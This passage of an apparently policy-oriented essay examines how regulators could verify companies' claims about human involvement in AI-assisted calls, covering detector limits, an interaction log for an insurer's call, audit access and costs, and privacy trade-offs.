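Software that detects AI writing isn't a reliable way to check claims about involvement. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested whether features such as variety of vocabulary reveal AI use. These features separated fully AI-generated text from human text with over 90% accuracy in most tests, though only 79% for one of the eight models. They were much less effective at distinguishing human text from AI-edited human text.

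Detectors can also be unfair to particular groups. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), several simple statistical detectors wrongly flagged over 99% of academic texts by non-native English speakers as AI-written. A regulator who ran such a detector on transcripts from a call centre in the Philippines might well conclude that AI had written everything the employees said.

Newer tools estimate how much of a text AI has edited. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes one that estimates whether AI changed each word and by how much. Given an edited word and an unedited one, it scores the edited word higher about 88.5% of the time. To score the whole text, it multiplies the share of words AI changed by the average size of the changes. A refusal letter in which AI lightly changed 80% of the words (size 0.25) scores 0.2, and so does one in which it completely replaced 20% (size 1). The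 first letter might need only a notice that AI corrected the grammar, while in the second AI might have rewritten the reason for the refusal.

*Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) similarly found that the amount of editing explained little about how detectors scored mixed texts, and that the type of editing mattered more. Such a score would be hard to turn into a level on a scale. It also can't show whether an employee thought about a sentence before reading it out.

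Calls are harder still to check, since the level can change partway through.

### Whether recipients notice a false label

Regulators often rely on complaints, but people may not notice that a label is false. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people 240 faces, half real and half AI-generated, while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Some faces had no label, and the others were labelled as made by AI or by a human, sometimes falsely. Brain responses to real and AI-generated faces hardly differed. When the label was false, responses matched the label more closely than the face's actual origin.

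This is weak evidence that people can't detect false labels. The estimated effects of labels on brain responses were small, and their margins of error included zero. The researchers had also looked for AI faces that an earlier group could reliably recognise, so viewers had some cues to judge by. False labels seemed to produce a stronger response of a kind linked to re-evaluation, which suggests that viewers may have noticed a mismatch.

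Still, a customer on the phone probably has less evidence to judge by than someone who looks at a face for four seconds. If the insurer described version B as "an employee answering in their own words", the customer would have little reason to complain.

### A log of one call

A company could make its claims checkable by keeping an interaction log, a record of what the person and the AI system each did during a call. For the insurer, it would need to include:

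- the time of each handover and who took over
- each suggestion the software showed, alongside the words the employee spoke
- the number of calls each operator had open at every moment
- how long the employee had a suggestion or file open before acting on it
- how often the employee changed or rejected a suggestion.

Suppose the insurer phones a customer about a refused claim. The call starts as version D and becomes version B when the supervisor takes over and begins reading out prompts. The log might look like this:

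| Time | What happens | Calls the operator has open |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The AI system identifies itself and explains the refusal | 12 |
| 3:00 | It gives an appeal deadline of 30 days, but the file says 60 | 12 |
| 3:20 | The customer disputes the refusal and an alert sounds | 12 |
| 4:00 | The supervisor opens the call and reads the transcript | 12 |
| 4:30 | The supervisor takes over and tells the customer that a person is now speaking | 12 |
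| 5:10 | A colleague takes over the other 11 calls | 1 |
| 7:00 | The software suggests the 30-day deadline again, and the employee opens the file | 1 |
| 7:25 | The employee tells the customer that the deadline is 60 days | 1 |
| 10:00 | The call ends | 1 |

The customer spent four and a half minutes in version D and five and a half in version B. An auditor could check that the insurer announced the change at the right moment. They could also see that the supervisor stepped in 70 seconds after the alert, which was about the refusal, not the wrong deadline.

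The log also shows that for 40 seconds after the handover, the supervisor was talking to this customer while still responsible for 11 other calls. The customer couldn't have noticed this. Nobody was watching those 11 calls during that time, which left more than seven minutes of AI conversation unsupervised in total, though the insurer may have described the calls as "human-supervised". In the soundboard dispute, regulators had no such record of how many calls each operator was handling.

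Suppose the AI system spoke 430 words before the handover and the employee spoke 480 afterwards, 384 of which came from the prompts. The employee saw 20 prompts, read 14 of them word for word, reworded five and corrected the deadline in one. The insurer could then choose between several accurate summaries:

| Claim | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A person spoke most of the words | 480 of 910 | 53% |
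| AI wrote most of the words | 430 + 384 = 814 of 910 | 89% |
| The employee changed many of the AI's suggestions | 6 of 20 | 30% |

A company would report the first or third figure if it wanted to seem human, and the second if it wanted to impress investors. The customer could not learn from any of these figures that the employee corrected the deadline. The correction only changed "thirty" to "sixty", so it barely affects a word count, and it counts the same as a change of phrasing in the override rate.

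The log should therefore keep the suggestions themselves, not just the percentages. An auditor who saw the two deadlines side by side could check the file and confirm that the employee was right.

Review times need similar care. The 25 seconds before the correction show that the employee had the file open, but not that they read it. Short times are more conclusive because they can rule out a check. If the employee started reading each of the other prompts aloud half a second after it appeared, they can't have checked it against the file first. The 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each refusal were also too short for them to have checked the case.

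### Who gets to see the log

Records don't help outsiders check a claim if only the company can see them. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), Nate had a dashboard that displayed its automation rate. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it and told employees the data was a trade secret. At Presto, executives knew how much work people were doing. In both cases, investors had to rely on what the company chose to report.

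An outside auditor would need access to the full log and the right to choose which calls to examine, because a company can prepare for a demonstration. The log would also have to include everyone who affects a call, wherever they work and whoever employs them. Otherwise, a company could leave out its contractors, as Presto did when it counted only restaurant staff. Auditors could compare the log with payroll records and contractors' invoices. Prosecutors say Nate used hundreds of contractors in the Philippines, and it would be difficult to pay that many people without leaving records.

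The cost of such an audit depends more on checking than on storage. The words, suggestions and times from a ten-minute call might take up 15 kilobytes as text, so a million calls would need only about 15 gigabytes. A random sample of 400 calls would let an auditor estimate a percentage to within about five percentage points, and checking them at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours. The sample hardly needs to grow with the number of calls, so a large insurer could easily afford the audit, while a business with two operators might not. Connecting the phone system, the AI product and the staff schedule could cost more than the audit, especially if they come from different suppliers.

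To limit record-keeping, regulators could require full logs only from companies that make claims about how much humans are involved, such as "mostly human" or a level on a scale. An insurer that discloses only its set-up, such as "one employee supervises twelve calls", would need to keep staffing records and handover times, but not a record of every suggestion. Descriptions of tasks are therefore much easier to verify than a graded scale, though the scale gives customers a shorter label.

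### Surveillance and privacy

A detailed log would also record nearly everything an employee does. The insurer could use it to find out who departs from the prompts most often and pressure them to stop. Employees would then have less freedom to correct the AI, so the log would weaken the human involvement it was meant to measure. If the insurer rewarded long review times instead, employees might leave files open without reading them.

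But the log could also protect employees from unfair blame. In the example, it records that the AI system gave the wrong deadline while the supervisor had twelve calls open, and that the employee later corrected it. Without the log, the insurer could more easily blame the supervisor for the whole mistake. Regulators could keep this benefit by letting employees see their own records and banning employers from using override rates to discipline them. Auditors could examine individual calls with names replaced by code numbers. These rules wouldn't remove all the pressure, because managers could still see who was slow.

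A log of every word also puts the customer's privacy at risk. A call about a refused claim may include medical details, debts or family problems, and the log is another copy that someone could steal or misuse. The insurer could store only the percentage of words that matched the prompts, but then an auditor couldn't check the calculation or find the wrong deadline.

As a reasonable compromise, the insurer could keep the full text until the customer's time to appeal runs out, then delete all but a small random sample. It could remove names and policy numbers from that sample and keep it until the next audit. Handover times and staffing numbers are much less sensitive, so the insurer could keep them for longer. Customers should also be able to get the log of their own call before the insurer deletes it, so that anyone who missed the real deadline because of what they heard has written proof.
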